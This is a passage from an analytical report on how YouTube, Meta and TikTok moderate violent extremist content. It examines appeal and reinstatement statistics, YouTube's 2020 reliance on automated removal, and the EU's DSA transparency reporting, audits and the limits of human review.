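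The number of appeals is also odd. Meta counted about 84,000 appeals against removals in Australia, which is more than 7,600 a month even if they were spread over the full eleven months of the regulator's period. The United States, with over twelve times as many people, had about 10,300 a month. The war that began in October 2023 may have produced a wave of removals and appeals, and it falls within the Australian period but not the American one. Meta may also have counted appeals differently for the two governments. Comparisons between companies are even harder. The OECD's *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online* surveyed the 50 largest content-sharing services and found that they use different metrics and definitions.

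Meta also gave US totals for account appeals across all its policies. It restored 1.3 million of the 2.5 million Instagram accounts whose owners appealed, or about half. On Facebook, it restored 1.8 million of 23.8 million, or 8%. High success rates are therefore not limited to extremism bans, but they don't apply to all bans.

### YouTube's figures for the whole world

YouTube published worldwide appeal figures for each policy because of the same Californian law. The statute, as printed in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), called for figures broken down by how content was flagged and by who or what acted on it, with artificial intelligence as a separate category in both. YouTube maintained that the law did not apply to it and reported voluntarily. It gave figures for violent extremism removals and appeals, but did not separate machine-flagged videos from user-flagged ones.

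| Violent extremism, worldwide | July–September 2023 | October–December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 163,417 | 365,112 |
| Appeals | 10,176 | 22,249 |
| Videos reinstated | 456 | 921 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.28% | 0.25% |

In both quarters, appeals over extremism had the lowest success rate of any policy YouTube listed. From October to December, YouTube reinstated videos after 12.7% of appeals about hateful content and 8.2% of appeals overall. YouTube may remove extremist videos more accurately than hateful ones, but reviewers may also hesitate to restore anything that resembles terrorist propaganda, and propagandists may file many hopeless appeals. In Australia, 7.4% of appeals over extremist videos succeeded, counting machine flags and user reports together.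 That is higher than the worldwide rate, but it is based on only 20 successful appeals.

These ratios are slightly inexact because some appeals in a quarter concern videos that YouTube removed in the previous quarter, and some reinstatements result from older appeals. YouTube also later found bugs in its reporting system. In May 2024, it lowered its count of reinstatements across all policies for July to September 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483. It did not say how many of the 4,700 reinstatements it subtracted were of extremist videos, so the 456 in the table may be too high.

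X Corp, the owner of X, sued California over the law in September 2023, and a settlement later blocked part of it, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Google's appeals page gives only totals for all policies combined. The version online in March 2025 listed 9,456,987 removals for one quarter, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements. Users had appealed 5.1% of removals, and 15% of those appeals succeeded. Removals have grown since then, and Google counted more than 20.7 million in the last six months of 2025.

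The success rate for appeals across all policies had nearly doubled from 8.2% in late 2023, while the number of removals was only 5% higher. This overall rate doesn't show whether the rate for extremist videos also rose. The overall rate had been higher still in the last quarter of 2019, when YouTube's first appeals data showed 24,000 reinstatements from 109,000 appeals, or 22%, according to Tubefilter, a news site about online video. YouTube later corrected that quarter's reinstatement data because it had wrongly counted some removed videos as reinstated.

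The rise from 8.2% to 15% could come from less accurate removals, more lenient reviewers, uploaders who had learned which appeals win, or a change in the mix of rules YouTube was enforcing.

### Most mistakes may never reach an appeal

Only 6% of YouTube's extremism removals led to an appeal in 2023. If a platform removed 100,000 videos, uploaders appealed 10% of the removals, and the platform granted 8% of the appeals, it would restore 800 videos, or 0.8% of everything it removed. That figure would not count any mistaken removals among the 90,000 that nobody appealed.

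The error rate is unknown because nobody has rechecked the 90,000 removals that were not appealed. Even if the platform decided all 10,000 appeals correctly, the 800 mistakes it found would make 0.8% the minimum error rate.

| Share of unappealed removals that were mistakes | Mistakes among 100,000 removals | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 2,600 | 2.6% |
| 8% | 8,000 | 8% |
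| 16% | 15,200 | 15.2% |

Published appeal figures are the same in every row of this table. A professional news channel with staff to deal with YouTube may appeal every decision against an innocent video. Someone who uploaded footage of an air strike from a phone and doesn't understand the English-language rules seems less likely to appeal, and may be less likely to do so than a propagandist with nothing to lose. This weakens the common assumption that the real answer must lie near the top of the table because anyone with an innocent video would complain.

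YouTube reported that it removed 528,529 videos for extremism over two quarters of 2023 and reinstated 1,377 after appeals. Those 1,377 were the only mistakes if every unappealed removal was correct. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, YouTube made about 22,400 mistakes and left about 21,000 legitimate videos offline.

Some of YouTube's rules also keep cases out of the count. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Community Guidelines strike or video removal*, an uploader who deletes a removed video keeps the strike but can't appeal again. Google's appeals page covers only appeals against video removals, not those from the owners of closed channels, who have the most to lose. YouTube doesn't publish how many channels it restores after closing them for extremism.

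The company is also judging its own work. Google states that a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision considers each appeal. This is a reasonable safeguard against one person's carelessness, but it does less to catch mistakes that the whole company shares. If YouTube's guidance leads reviewers to treat a militia's flag in a news report as promotion, a senior reviewer who follows the same guidance will uphold the removal, and the appeal will count as evidence that the removal was right. A reviewer may also restore a video that did break the rules. Outside bodies hear some disputes, but the figures here cover only the platforms' own decisions.

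Rechecking a random sample of removals wouldn't take much work. If careful reviewers rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen removals and found 40 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 4%, plus or minus about 1.2 percentage points. That sample would be better evidence about wrongful removals than the 32,425 appeals YouTube received about extremist videos in the second half of 2023. But YouTube concedes that the margins of error for its Violative View Rate, which also comes from a sample, don't account for reviewers' mistakes. An audit of removals would have the same weakness unless somebody also tested its reviewers.

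## What happened when YouTube relied less on reviewers in 2020?

YouTube's records from 2020 give some indirect evidence of what reviewers catch, because far fewer of them were working for several months that year. On 16 March, early in the coronavirus pandemic, YouTube announced that it was reducing the number of staff in some offices. It said its automated systems would "start removing some content without human review" and warned that they would probably remove some videos that broke no rule.

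### What YouTube changed

YouTube explained its reasoning that August in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With so few reviewers, it chose to "cast a wider net" and let its software remove videos that no person had checked. Limiting the software to the number of flags reviewers could handle would have kept decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online.

YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety to remove as much violating material as possible. Its examples of innocent videos removed this way were dares and challenges that might endanger children. It gave no example of a video its software had wrongly treated as extremist.

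To limit the harm from mistakes, YouTube stopped issuing strikes for videos it removed without human review, unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules. This made uploaders less likely to lose a whole channel because of the software's errors. YouTube also put extra resources into appeals, although in March it had expected them to take longer than usual.

For many videos, no person looked at them until someone appealed their removal. From April to June, YouTube removed 10.8 million videos that machines had flagged and received about 325,000 appeals. Checking the appeals took about 3% as many decisions as checking all of those videos before removal would have.

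### Removals doubled, and so did the success rate of appeals

The new system was in place for the last 16 days of the first quarter of 2020 and all of the second. The table compares those two quarters with one before the pandemic and one well after the change. The figures cover every YouTube policy, not just extremism.

| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
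| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6,111,008 | 11,401,696 | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 108,779 | 165,941 | 325,439 | 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 23,471 | 41,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 |
| Appeals ÷ removals | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Reinstatements ÷ appeals | 22% | 25% | 49% | 11% |
| Reinstatements ÷ removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

The 2019 figures come from Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) and predate YouTube's revisions. The exact removal totals for 2020 come from NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site. The 2020 appeal figures come from MyJoyOnline (2020), and the rounded 2020 reinstatement figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The last column comes from Google (2022).

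Between the first and second quarters of 2020, removals rose by 87%, from 6,111,008 to 11,401,696. YouTube's August post called this "more than double", which its published totals don't support. Removals for violent extremism rose about three and a half times, from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Extremism's share of all removals rose from about 4% to 8%.

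Appeals rose by 96%, only slightly more than removals, so uploaders were hardly more likely to appeal a removal than before. But their appeals succeeded twice as often, and YouTube reinstated almost four times as many videos. Compared with the first quarter, when it received about 166,000 appeals, YouTube received about 159,000 more and reinstated about 120,000 more videos. If 166,000 of the appeals succeeded at the first-quarter rate, about three quarters of the other 159,000 must have succeeded.

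A few months earlier, YouTube's creator liaison, Matt Koval, had defended the 22% success rate for late 2019, comparing it with 19.2% at Reddit and 24.2% at Facebook. Tubefilter quoted him as writing that a "super high" rate would suggest that YouTube made a lot of errors when it removed videos.

Facebook also turned to automation that spring, but it said less publicly about the results. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the company "may be a little less effective in the near term", as Michigan Public (2020) reported. He could have meant that Facebook would miss more harmful posts, remove more innocent ones, or both. Facebook later reported removing 22.5 million posts for hate speech from April to June, according to TheWrap, but that figure doesn't cover mistaken removals or extremist content.

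### The reviewers come back

In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human moderators. He said people's decisions "tend to be more nuanced in areas like hate speech, medical misinformation or harassment" (interview reposted by Low, 2020). According to Tubefilter, he also said YouTube had known from the beginning that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans".

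Mohan's three examples did not include violent extremism. In August, YouTube had said only that it was sending returning reviewers to "the highest impact areas". It is therefore unclear how soon people resumed checking most extremist flags.

The emergency continued after September 2020. In April 2021, YouTube (2021) announced that it would "continue to rely more on technology" because infections were rising in some parts of the world. By the third quarter of 2022, removals had fallen back to about their pre-pandemic level, and 11% of appeals succeeded that quarter.

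### What had the reviewers been catching?

YouTube's August post gives a rare clue to how often reviewers normally reject machine flags. YouTube wrote that "each quarter, millions of videos" flagged by its systems turn out not to break the rules when people evaluate them. "Millions" means at least two million. In the first quarter of 2020, YouTube removed 6.1 million videos, including those that people had flagged first. If reviewers cleared two million machine-flagged videos that quarter, they cleared at least about 25% of the machine-flagged videos that YouTube either removed or cleared (2 ÷ 8.1).

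The share would be somewhat lower in a busier quarter. From April to June 2019, YouTube removed about nine million videos, and machines had flagged 7.8 million of them (87%). Adding two million cleared videos to those 7.8 million would make the cleared videos 20% of the total. These estimates show that YouTube's reviewers did much more than approve the software's choices, but they are minimums for all policies combined and don't show how often reviewers rejected extremist flags.

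The jump in extremism removals suggests that reviewers' rejection rate could have been much higher for extremist flags. Suppose the software flagged the same number of extremist videos in both quarters, and reviewers checked every flag in the first quarter and none in the second. The additional 661,000 removals would then be videos that reviewers would have cleared. Since YouTube removed 921,000 extremist videos in the second quarter, reviewers would normally have rejected about 72% of extremist flags.

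That estimate could easily be too high. YouTube's "wider net" may have caught videos with scores too low for the software to flag in normal times, and rule-breaking videos that reviewers would never have had time to judge. People may also have uploaded more extremist material. They were certainly using YouTube differently. By August, there were so many "premieres" (scheduled first showings of a video) that YouTube had to limit how often some channels could hold them.

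But 72% could also be too low. Some reviewers were still working in the second quarter, and any flagged videos they cleared don't appear among the removals. YouTube did not announce how many of its roughly 10,000 moderators had stopped work, so the share of flagged videos that people reviewed in those months is unknown. The first quarter is also an imperfect baseline because it includes 16 days of the new system. If YouTube removed extremist videos at the second quarter's average pace on those days, it removed about 162,000 in that time and 98,000 in the previous 75 days. At that earlier pace, a normal quarter would have had about 119,000 removals, and the true increase would have been nearly eightfold.

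Removal counts can also change sharply for reasons unrelated to reviewers, as YouTube's extremism count did in late 2023, when war began in Gaza. YouTube's total for all policies varies a great deal too. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives 8,988,500 removals for the second quarter of 2019. Removals in the second quarter of 2020 were only 27% higher than that, not 87%.

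### Why the appeals don't settle it for extremism

The doubling of the appeal success rate is harder to explain, because more uploads alone would not make a larger share of appeals succeed. But YouTube published that rate only for all policies together, and the mix of removals had changed. Child safety became the most common reason for removal, at 33.5% of the total, according to MyJoyOnline. Many of the successful appeals could have been about videos of dares and challenges rather than extremist content.

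Extremist videos made up only 8.1% of removals. If their uploaders were as likely to appeal as everyone else, they made about 26,000 of the 325,000 appeals. YouTube could then have reached its 161,000 reinstatements by granting 54% of the other appeals if all 26,000 failed, or 45% if all 26,000 succeeded. The overall rate of 49% is therefore compatible with any success rate for extremist videos. Appeals over extremism succeeded less often than any others in late 2023, so their success rate in 2020 was probably below 49%.

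The appeals process had changed as well. Reviewers may have been more willing to reverse a decision they knew software had made than to overrule a colleague. Uploaders had less reason to appeal because YouTube issued fewer strikes, but they also had more wrongful removals to contest. These effects may have roughly cancelled out, which could explain why the share of removals appealed hardly changed.

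So few people appealed that the number of mistakes is uncertain even for all policies together. If the second quarter would otherwise have resembled the first, and YouTube was right to reinstate the additional 120,000 videos, reviewers would have prevented at least that many mistakes. The maximum is 5.3 million, if every additional removal was a mistake. The actual number is presumably between the two, since YouTube's software must have caught some harmful videos that its reduced staff would have missed.

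The best evidence on extremism is YouTube's own statement that it accepted lower accuracy in this area and so removed more videos that didn't break its rules. YouTube had little reason to invent these errors, though it had some reason to present them as a deliberate choice. The statement supports the view that human review before removal was valuable in 2020, but YouTube didn't say how many of the 921,000 removals were wrong.

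The size of the benefit to viewers is also unclear. YouTube estimated that 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules, according to The Washington Post's *YouTube argues it’s getting better at removing hate speech*. Google put the figure at 0.10% to 0.11% for the third quarter of 2022. Over roughly the same period, the success rate of appeals fell from 49% to 11%. So YouTube seems to have reduced views of harmful material without keeping the high reversal rate of 2020. Better software, returning reviewers or a different mix of uploads could each have contributed.

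The results from 2020 can't be applied directly to YouTube's current classifiers, because the company has had six more years of reviewers' decisions to train them on and the emergency cut-offs were unusually aggressive. Reviewers have again been checking many flags before removal, so lower appeal success rates since 2020 don't prove that the software is safe to use alone.

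## What do the European Union's mandatory reports show?

In 2020, YouTube chose which figures to publish about its switch to automation, and it did not publish a separate appeal success rate for extremist videos. European Union law now requires the largest platforms to report twice a year, on a standard form, how many moderation decisions their software made alone and how accurate it was. The form separates out terrorist content in the removal counts, but not in the figures for accuracy or appeals. The reports therefore show much more about automation in general than about how often software is wrong about extremism.

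### Two laws with different demands

The broader law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms, which according to KPMG are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram.

The DSA does not require a person to watch a video before a platform removes it. The law focuses on what the platform discloses and what the user can do afterwards. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a post must send the user a statement of reasons, including whether software found the post and what part, if any, automation played in the decision.

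Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform, compared with the 30 days YouTube allowed in 2023. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform can't take them "solely on the basis of automated means". That guarantees some human involvement, but supervision is a weaker requirement than YouTube's own promise that every appeal goes to human review. A platform might argue that an employee who approves a batch of software recommendations is supervising them. Users can also take a dispute to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Glismann (2026) reported in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that the centre found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases.

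Three other articles require public reporting. Article 15 requires companies to report at least once a year on how they moderate content, including what they use automated tools for, how accurate those tools are, their possible error rate and the safeguards around them. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report every six months, break down the accuracy figures by official EU language, and describe their human moderators. Article 24 adds figures on disputes and suspensions, and requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission.

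The narrower law, Regulation (EU) 2021/784, covers only terrorist content, and it does call for human checks. A platform must remove a post within one hour of a national authority's order. An authority can also declare a platform "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because it has received two or more final removal orders within a year. The platform must then take specific measures to protect its service. It chooses the measures, and the authority can't force it to use automated tools. But if it uses technical measures, Article 5 requires safeguards, in particular "human oversight and verification", to avoid removing other material.

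This duty is the closest either law comes to YouTube's old promise that people verify what machines flag, but it still falls short of it. Verification could mean confirming every flag or rechecking a few. The duty also applies to the specific measures of an exposed platform, not to every classifier a company runs by choice. The regulation excludes material shared for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, much as YouTube's context exemption does.

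Article 7 of that regulation requires a yearly report, due before 1 March, from any platform that acted against terrorist content in the previous year. The platform must describe how it finds such content and stops it from reappearing, especially where it uses automated tools. It must also count the items it removed after orders or through specific measures, the complaints it received about them and the items it restored. These complaint figures cover only terrorist content, an advantage over the DSA's. But platforms don't have to count everything they remove voluntarily under their own rules, and neither law requires them to report how many machine flags their reviewers rejected.

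### A row for terrorist content

Companies used to design their own DSA reports, with different categories and file formats. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these with a common template. Platforms had to start collecting data for it on 1 July 2025. The largest had until the end of February 2026 to publish their first reports using it, covering the second half of 2025. Reports on the first half of 2026 were due by the end of August. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to an August 2026 report for Google's services, including YouTube.

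In the template, terrorist content is category 10d, one of five subcategories of "Risk for public security". This category is narrower than violent-extremist content. "Illegal organizations" has a separate row, and hate speech and general incitement to violence have rows under other headings. Companies must count each item only once, in the category that fits it best, so two companies could put the same neo-Nazi video in different rows while both follow the instructions.

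The template also has one sheet for content removed as illegal and another for content removed for breaking the platform's own rules. If YouTube removes an armed group's execution video under its extremism policy, the removal belongs on the second sheet, even though the video may well be illegal too. Google says it handles legal notices in a similar order. It may act under its own policies if the content breaks them, and otherwise it considers local law. Anyone who read only the sheet for illegal content could conclude that a platform had removed hardly any terrorist material.

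The following table shows which figures the template separates by category.

| Figure in the template | Separate figure for terrorist content? | Other ways it is divided |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from national authorities | Yes | Country |
| Legal notices from users and trusted flaggers | Yes | Law or platform rules, for the action taken |
| Measures on the platform's own initiative | Yes | Law or platform rules; type of restriction |
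| Own-initiative measures that were solely automated | Yes | Law or platform rules |
| Notices that software alone processed | No | Trusted flaggers |
| Accuracy, precision and recall of automation | No | Language; type of system |
| Complaints and reversals | No | Type of restriction |
| Out-of-court disputes | No | Outcome |
| Machine flags that reviewers rejected | No field at all | None |

In these reports, "own initiative" covers every measure that didn't follow an authority's order or a formal legal notice. Google counts a removal as its own initiative even when an ordinary user flagged the video for breaking YouTube's rules. The total for terrorist content therefore mixes machine flags with user flags, and only the automation column can separate them.

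That column's heading, "Number of measures taken after detection with solely automated means", sounds like a count of everything that software found. The European Commission's instructions define it as measures the platform took "solely using automated means", which sounds like a count of decisions made without a person. Google's answers to Australia's eSafety Commissioner show how much these counts can differ. Of every 1,000 extremist videos from Australia, software was first to flag 953, and only about 130 of those had no human review. A company with the same record could enter 953 if it followed the heading or about 130 if it followed the instructions. At Facebook, where people saw fewer than one in twenty detections, the two counts would probably be much closer.

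On another sheet, companies count measures "solely taken by automated means" and measures "not taken by automated means". A video that software flags and a reviewer then removes fits neither description well. It presumably belongs in the second count, because a person made the decision, but the instructions don't cover this case, which is the usual one for extremist videos on YouTube.

When a reviewer leaves a flagged video up, the platform takes no measure, so the template has no place to count that video. Even a perfectly completed report therefore doesn't include the total number of machine flags, and without that total nobody can calculate what share of them reviewers saw or what share they rejected.

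### What "accurate" can mean

The template has separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall. In their usual sense, precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software removed. Accuracy is the share of all items, removed or not, that the software handled correctly.

| | Formula |
|---|---|
| Precision | Correct removals ÷ all removals |
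| Recall | Correct removals ÷ all items that break the rules |
| Accuracy | (Correct removals + items rightly left alone) ÷ all items |

These can move in opposite directions. In the invented example from the first section, where 135 of 1,000 videos break the rules, the platform lowers its cut-off for automatic removal from 0.95 to 0.80. Treating automatic removal as the software's only decision gives these results:

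| | Cut-off at 0.95 | Cut-off at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removals | 50 | 110 |
| Wrong automatic removals | 2 | 11 |
| Precision | 96% | 90% |
| Recall | 36% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 91.1% | 95.3% |

Accuracy improves by four percentage points even though wrongful removals rise from 2 to 11, because the software also catches 51 more videos that break the rules, and accuracy counts a missed video the same as a wrongly removed one. Precision, the share of removed videos that broke the rules, would matter to a news archive whose footage was wrongly removed.

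The Commission asks companies to report all three measures "for automatically removed content", which makes the terms harder to interpret. If a company looks only at content that its software removed, accuracy is the same as precision and recall has no obvious meaning, because the sample excludes everything the software left alone, including what it missed. In the example, a company could honestly report an accuracy of either 95.3% or 90% for the same software. Companies do have to explain and justify their choice of indicator, so a careful reader can sometimes find out which one they used.

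The reports could include accuracy figures for extremism, because companies must use separate rows for each type of moderation system, and the instructions give "per classifier" as an example. A platform that runs a classifier only for terrorist content could therefore give it its own row. But a company could also treat all its video classifiers as one type of system, and this part of the template has no row for terrorist content. The other optional breakdown, by "category of content", refers to formats such as video and text, not policy areas.

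When companies calculate the accuracy of moderation in each language, they must leave out videos that break the rules only through their images. Silent footage of an execution, for example, would not count towards the accuracy figure for any language.

### YouTube's notices and orders

Google's last report in its own format covers January to June 2025. YouTube received 741,820 legal notices from people and organisations in the EU. More than half were about copyright, and 2,323, or about 0.3%, were about violent extremism. Software processed 221,631 of the 741,820 notices, or 30%, with no human involvement. Google didn't divide that number by subject, so software alone could have handled anywhere from none to all of the extremism notices.

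Legal notices are also weak evidence of how YouTube finds extremist videos, because they are separate from the ordinary flag button and machines flag most of the extremist videos that YouTube removes. The small number of notices shows that few people in the EU use this legal route for extremism, but YouTube may still have a lot of it to deal with.

Google also reported 36 orders from national authorities to remove content from YouTube, 27 of them for hate speech and nine for other reasons. It listed none under terrorism, but authorities may still have ordered such removals, because this part of the report covers only orders that meet the conditions of the DSA, and authorities can order the removal of terrorist content under the separate regulation. YouTube took a median of 17 days to act on the 36 orders, far longer than the one hour allowed for terrorist content.

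TikTok's report for July to December 2024 did include a figure for terrorism. France requested the removal of 197 items of terrorist content, more than any other European country, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025). These requests came from a public authority, so they also don't show what happens after a machine flags content.

In the harmonised reports, YouTube's own removals of terrorist content belong in row 10d of the sheet for breaches of platform rules. Maynard, who built an independent dashboard of the reports for the second half of 2025, notes that Google gives separate figures for ordinary content and advertisements, which the dashboard adds together unless the user selects one. An automation share for "YouTube" can therefore include a large number of rejected advertisements, which reviewers and software handle differently from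 videos of armed groups. The dashboard also treats empty cells as zero or not applicable, but the Commission's instructions use zero for something that could have happened but didn't and a blank for a row that doesn't apply to the service.

### TikTok's 2.5 million possible mistakes

TikTok has given clearer overall figures for automation. It removed about 112 million items in the EU from July to December 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as accurate.

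If those percentages apply to the whole 112 million, software removed about 105 million items by itself and was wrong about 2.5 million of them:

112 million × 0.938 × (1 − 0.976) ≈ 2.5 million

People took part in the decision on the other 7 million or so. These figures cover every TikTok policy and include livestreams, advertisements, product listings and comments as well as videos, so the 2.5 million is not an estimate of wrongly removed extremist videos. The largest groups of removals involved regulated goods and sensitive or mature themes.

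The overall accuracy rate wouldn't reveal even a very bad record on extremism. Suppose that 1% of TikTok's automated removals were for extremist content and half of those were mistakes. That would be about 525,000 wrongful removals, but TikTok could still report an overall accuracy rate of 97.6% if only 1.9% of its other automated removals were mistakes.

The 97.6% is a share of automated decisions, so it is closer to precision than to overall accuracy. Its reliability depends on what TikTok means by confirming a decision. If trained reviewers rechecked a random sample, 97.6% is a reasonable estimate for all automated removals, which implies an error rate of about 2.4%. If TikTok counted every decision as confirmed unless a user successfully appealed, the true figure could be much lower, because most people don't appeal.

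TikTok's earlier figures suggest that its accuracy rate isn't simply based on successful appeals. From July to December 2024 it removed about 21.2 million items in the EU, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and it reinstated almost 1.5 million, or about 7%, after users contested its decisions. For the following six months, TikTok claims an accuracy rate of 99.2% in its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*, which would mean that only 0.8% of removals were wrong. Mistakes are unlikely to have fallen by almost nine tenths in half a year. Some of the 1.5 million items may have been under a lesser restriction than removal, people may have made many of the original decisions, or TikTok may restore some items without accepting that it made a mistake.

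TikTok's worldwide figures, which cover only videos and again include every policy, suggest the same conclusion. The figures for the three quarters come from Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, IT-Online's *TikTok removed more than 1m SA videos in Q4 2025* (2026) and allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 800,000 Videos in Kenya for Platform Violations*.

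| Worldwide, videos | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 204.5 million | 175.3 million | 184.0 million |
| Removed by automation | 186.6 million | 152.6 million | 178.0 million |
| Automated share | 91% | 87% | 97% |
| Reinstated | 8.95 million | 8.36 million | 8.84 million |
| Reinstated ÷ removed | 4.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

In the second half of 2025, TikTok reinstated about 4.6% of the videos it removed worldwide, nearly twice the 2.4% error rate it reported for automated decisions in the EU. The EU rate also covers comments, which could explain some of the difference if TikTok's software is more accurate on them or if few people contest a deleted comment. Some videos reinstated in one quarter may also have been removed in the previous one. Even so, 2.4% looks low beside the worldwide reinstatement rate, which leaves out mistakes that nobody contested.

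The automated share of TikTok's removals rose from 87% to 97% in one quarter. The number of videos removed in other ways fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million, while the reinstated share of removals hardly changed. If software much worse than reviewers had taken over that many decisions, the reinstated share should have risen, so this is modest evidence that the software handled the extra work about as well as reviewers had. But TikTok might have passed only easy cases to the software or changed how it classifies removals, and these totals again don't isolate extremist content.

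TikTok's EU reports are also hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) counted around 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. Six months later the total had quadrupled, but it included comments for the first time. If removals of everything else had stayed level, comments would make up about three quarters of the new total. Adding comments may also explain why reported accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.6%. If comments made up three quarters of automated decisions, an error rate of 2.9% on comments and an unchanged 0.8% on everything else would produce the new average. So would error rates of 1% on comments and 6.6% on everything else.

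Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads between January and June 2026. Automated systems removed 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler (2026) in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. That leaves about 6 million removals involving people. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Extremist videos may still get as many human checks as before if TikTok moved its remaining reviewers to the hardest policies, but the reported totals combine all policies, so nobody can use them to confirm that it did.

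YouTube's 86.4% human review share in Australia and TikTok's 5.9% in the EU can't be compared directly because they cover different content. Google's figure is the share of confirmed extremist videos that went to a reviewer, while TikTok's covers all kinds of material, including terrorist propaganda, comments and product listings. TikTok could be sending most of its extremist videos to human reviewers and still report 94% automation overall.

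### The decisions database

The public database could narrow this gap, because it holds individual decisions instead of totals. The Commission has run it since 25 September 2023, and anyone can search and download the anonymised statements of reasons. Platforms record whether software detected the item and, separately, whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. This avoids the template's main problem, because a company can report that software found a video without labelling a reviewer's decision to remove it as automated.

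In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) examined 439 million database statements from eight very large platforms to study how platforms use automation and in which countries their decisions apply. With that many statements, a researcher can compare platforms in a way that no company's own report allows. But the platforms describe their own decisions, and two companies may define partial and full automation differently. If an employee sets a rule that deletes every copy of a known video, one company might call each deletion fully automated and another might call it partially automated.

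Checking the database against the reports has also become easier. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), both now use the same categories and keywords, so people can look for mismatches on a large scale. Previously, researchers comparing the two for terrorist content had to guess how each platform's labels corresponded to the database's.

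Comparing a company's report with the database could settle how the company interpreted the template's confusing column. Suppose a platform reports 50,000 removals of terrorist content and enters 45,000 of them as solely automated. Suppose also that the database has 50,000 matching statements, of which 45,000 list automated detection but only 6,000 list a fully automated decision. The 45,000 in the report matches the number of automated detections, so the platform evidently counted detections in that column. People checked most of those videos, but someone who read only the report would conclude that most removals were fully automated.

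A platform's report and the database can differ without either being wrong. A platform doesn't have to send a statement of reasons for mass commercial spam or when it has no contact details for the user, but it may still count the removal in its report. Agreement between them is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because the same company supplies both sets of figures and could make the same mistake in both. Like the reports, the database leaves out flags that reviewers reject, because those flags produce no statement of reasons.

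### Who checks the figures?

The DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. They must publish the auditor's report within three months of receiving it, along with a report on how they will carry out its recommendations. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform complied with its duties, which include reporting on automation and handling complaints. An auditor can confirm that a company published every required figure without establishing how often its software made mistakes.

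The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) has audited YouTube twice. Google states that EY completed the second audit on 27 August 2025 and that it covered the year to 31 May 2025. Platforms began collecting data for the common template a month after that year ended, so the second audit could not test any of YouTube's figures in the harmonised reports. If the next audit covered the following twelve months, it would be the first that could examine the report of February 2026.

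Platforms had published another round of audits by December 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call these documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library that researchers can connect to an AI assistant. For readers interested in extremist videos, an audit would be most useful if the auditor had sampled removals that the platform labelled as automated, checked that no person had been involved, and asked whether the platform's accuracy rate came from a proper recheck. Such a test of individual decisions would be more useful than an opinion on whether the company had filled in every field.

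The European Commission can also investigate platforms itself. It has preliminarily found that Meta failed to give users a proper way to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The finding doesn't concern extremist content in particular, but it affects how to read Meta's complaint figures. If people on Facebook and Instagram find it hard to contest a removal, Meta will report fewer complaints and fewer reversals, however many mistakes its software makes.

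## When a person does review a flag, how good is the check?

An auditor could confirm that a person handled every flag a platform labels as reviewed and still not know whether any reviewer judged the video independently. A reviewer who sees that the software has labeled a video terrorist propaganda and clicks "confirm" after five seconds adds as much to the share of flags counted as reviewed as one who watches to the end.

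Suppose a human rights archive uploaded the two-minute clip of an armed group killing prisoners, and a narrator gives the date, the place and the victims' names in the last thirty seconds. A reviewer can only find that context by watching that far with the sound on and understanding the language. Someone who stops after twenty seconds has seen an emblem, some weapons and a killing, and will probably uphold the flag.

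| What affects the check | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Time for each video | The reviewer has to decide before the context appears |
| How much the reviewer watches | Skipping through the clip misses the narration |
| The machine's verdict | A reviewer who sees it first may look for reasons to agree |
| Language | The reviewer guesses from the pictures or relies on machine translation |
| Training | The reviewer can't tell a group's own broadcast from a news report that reuses it |
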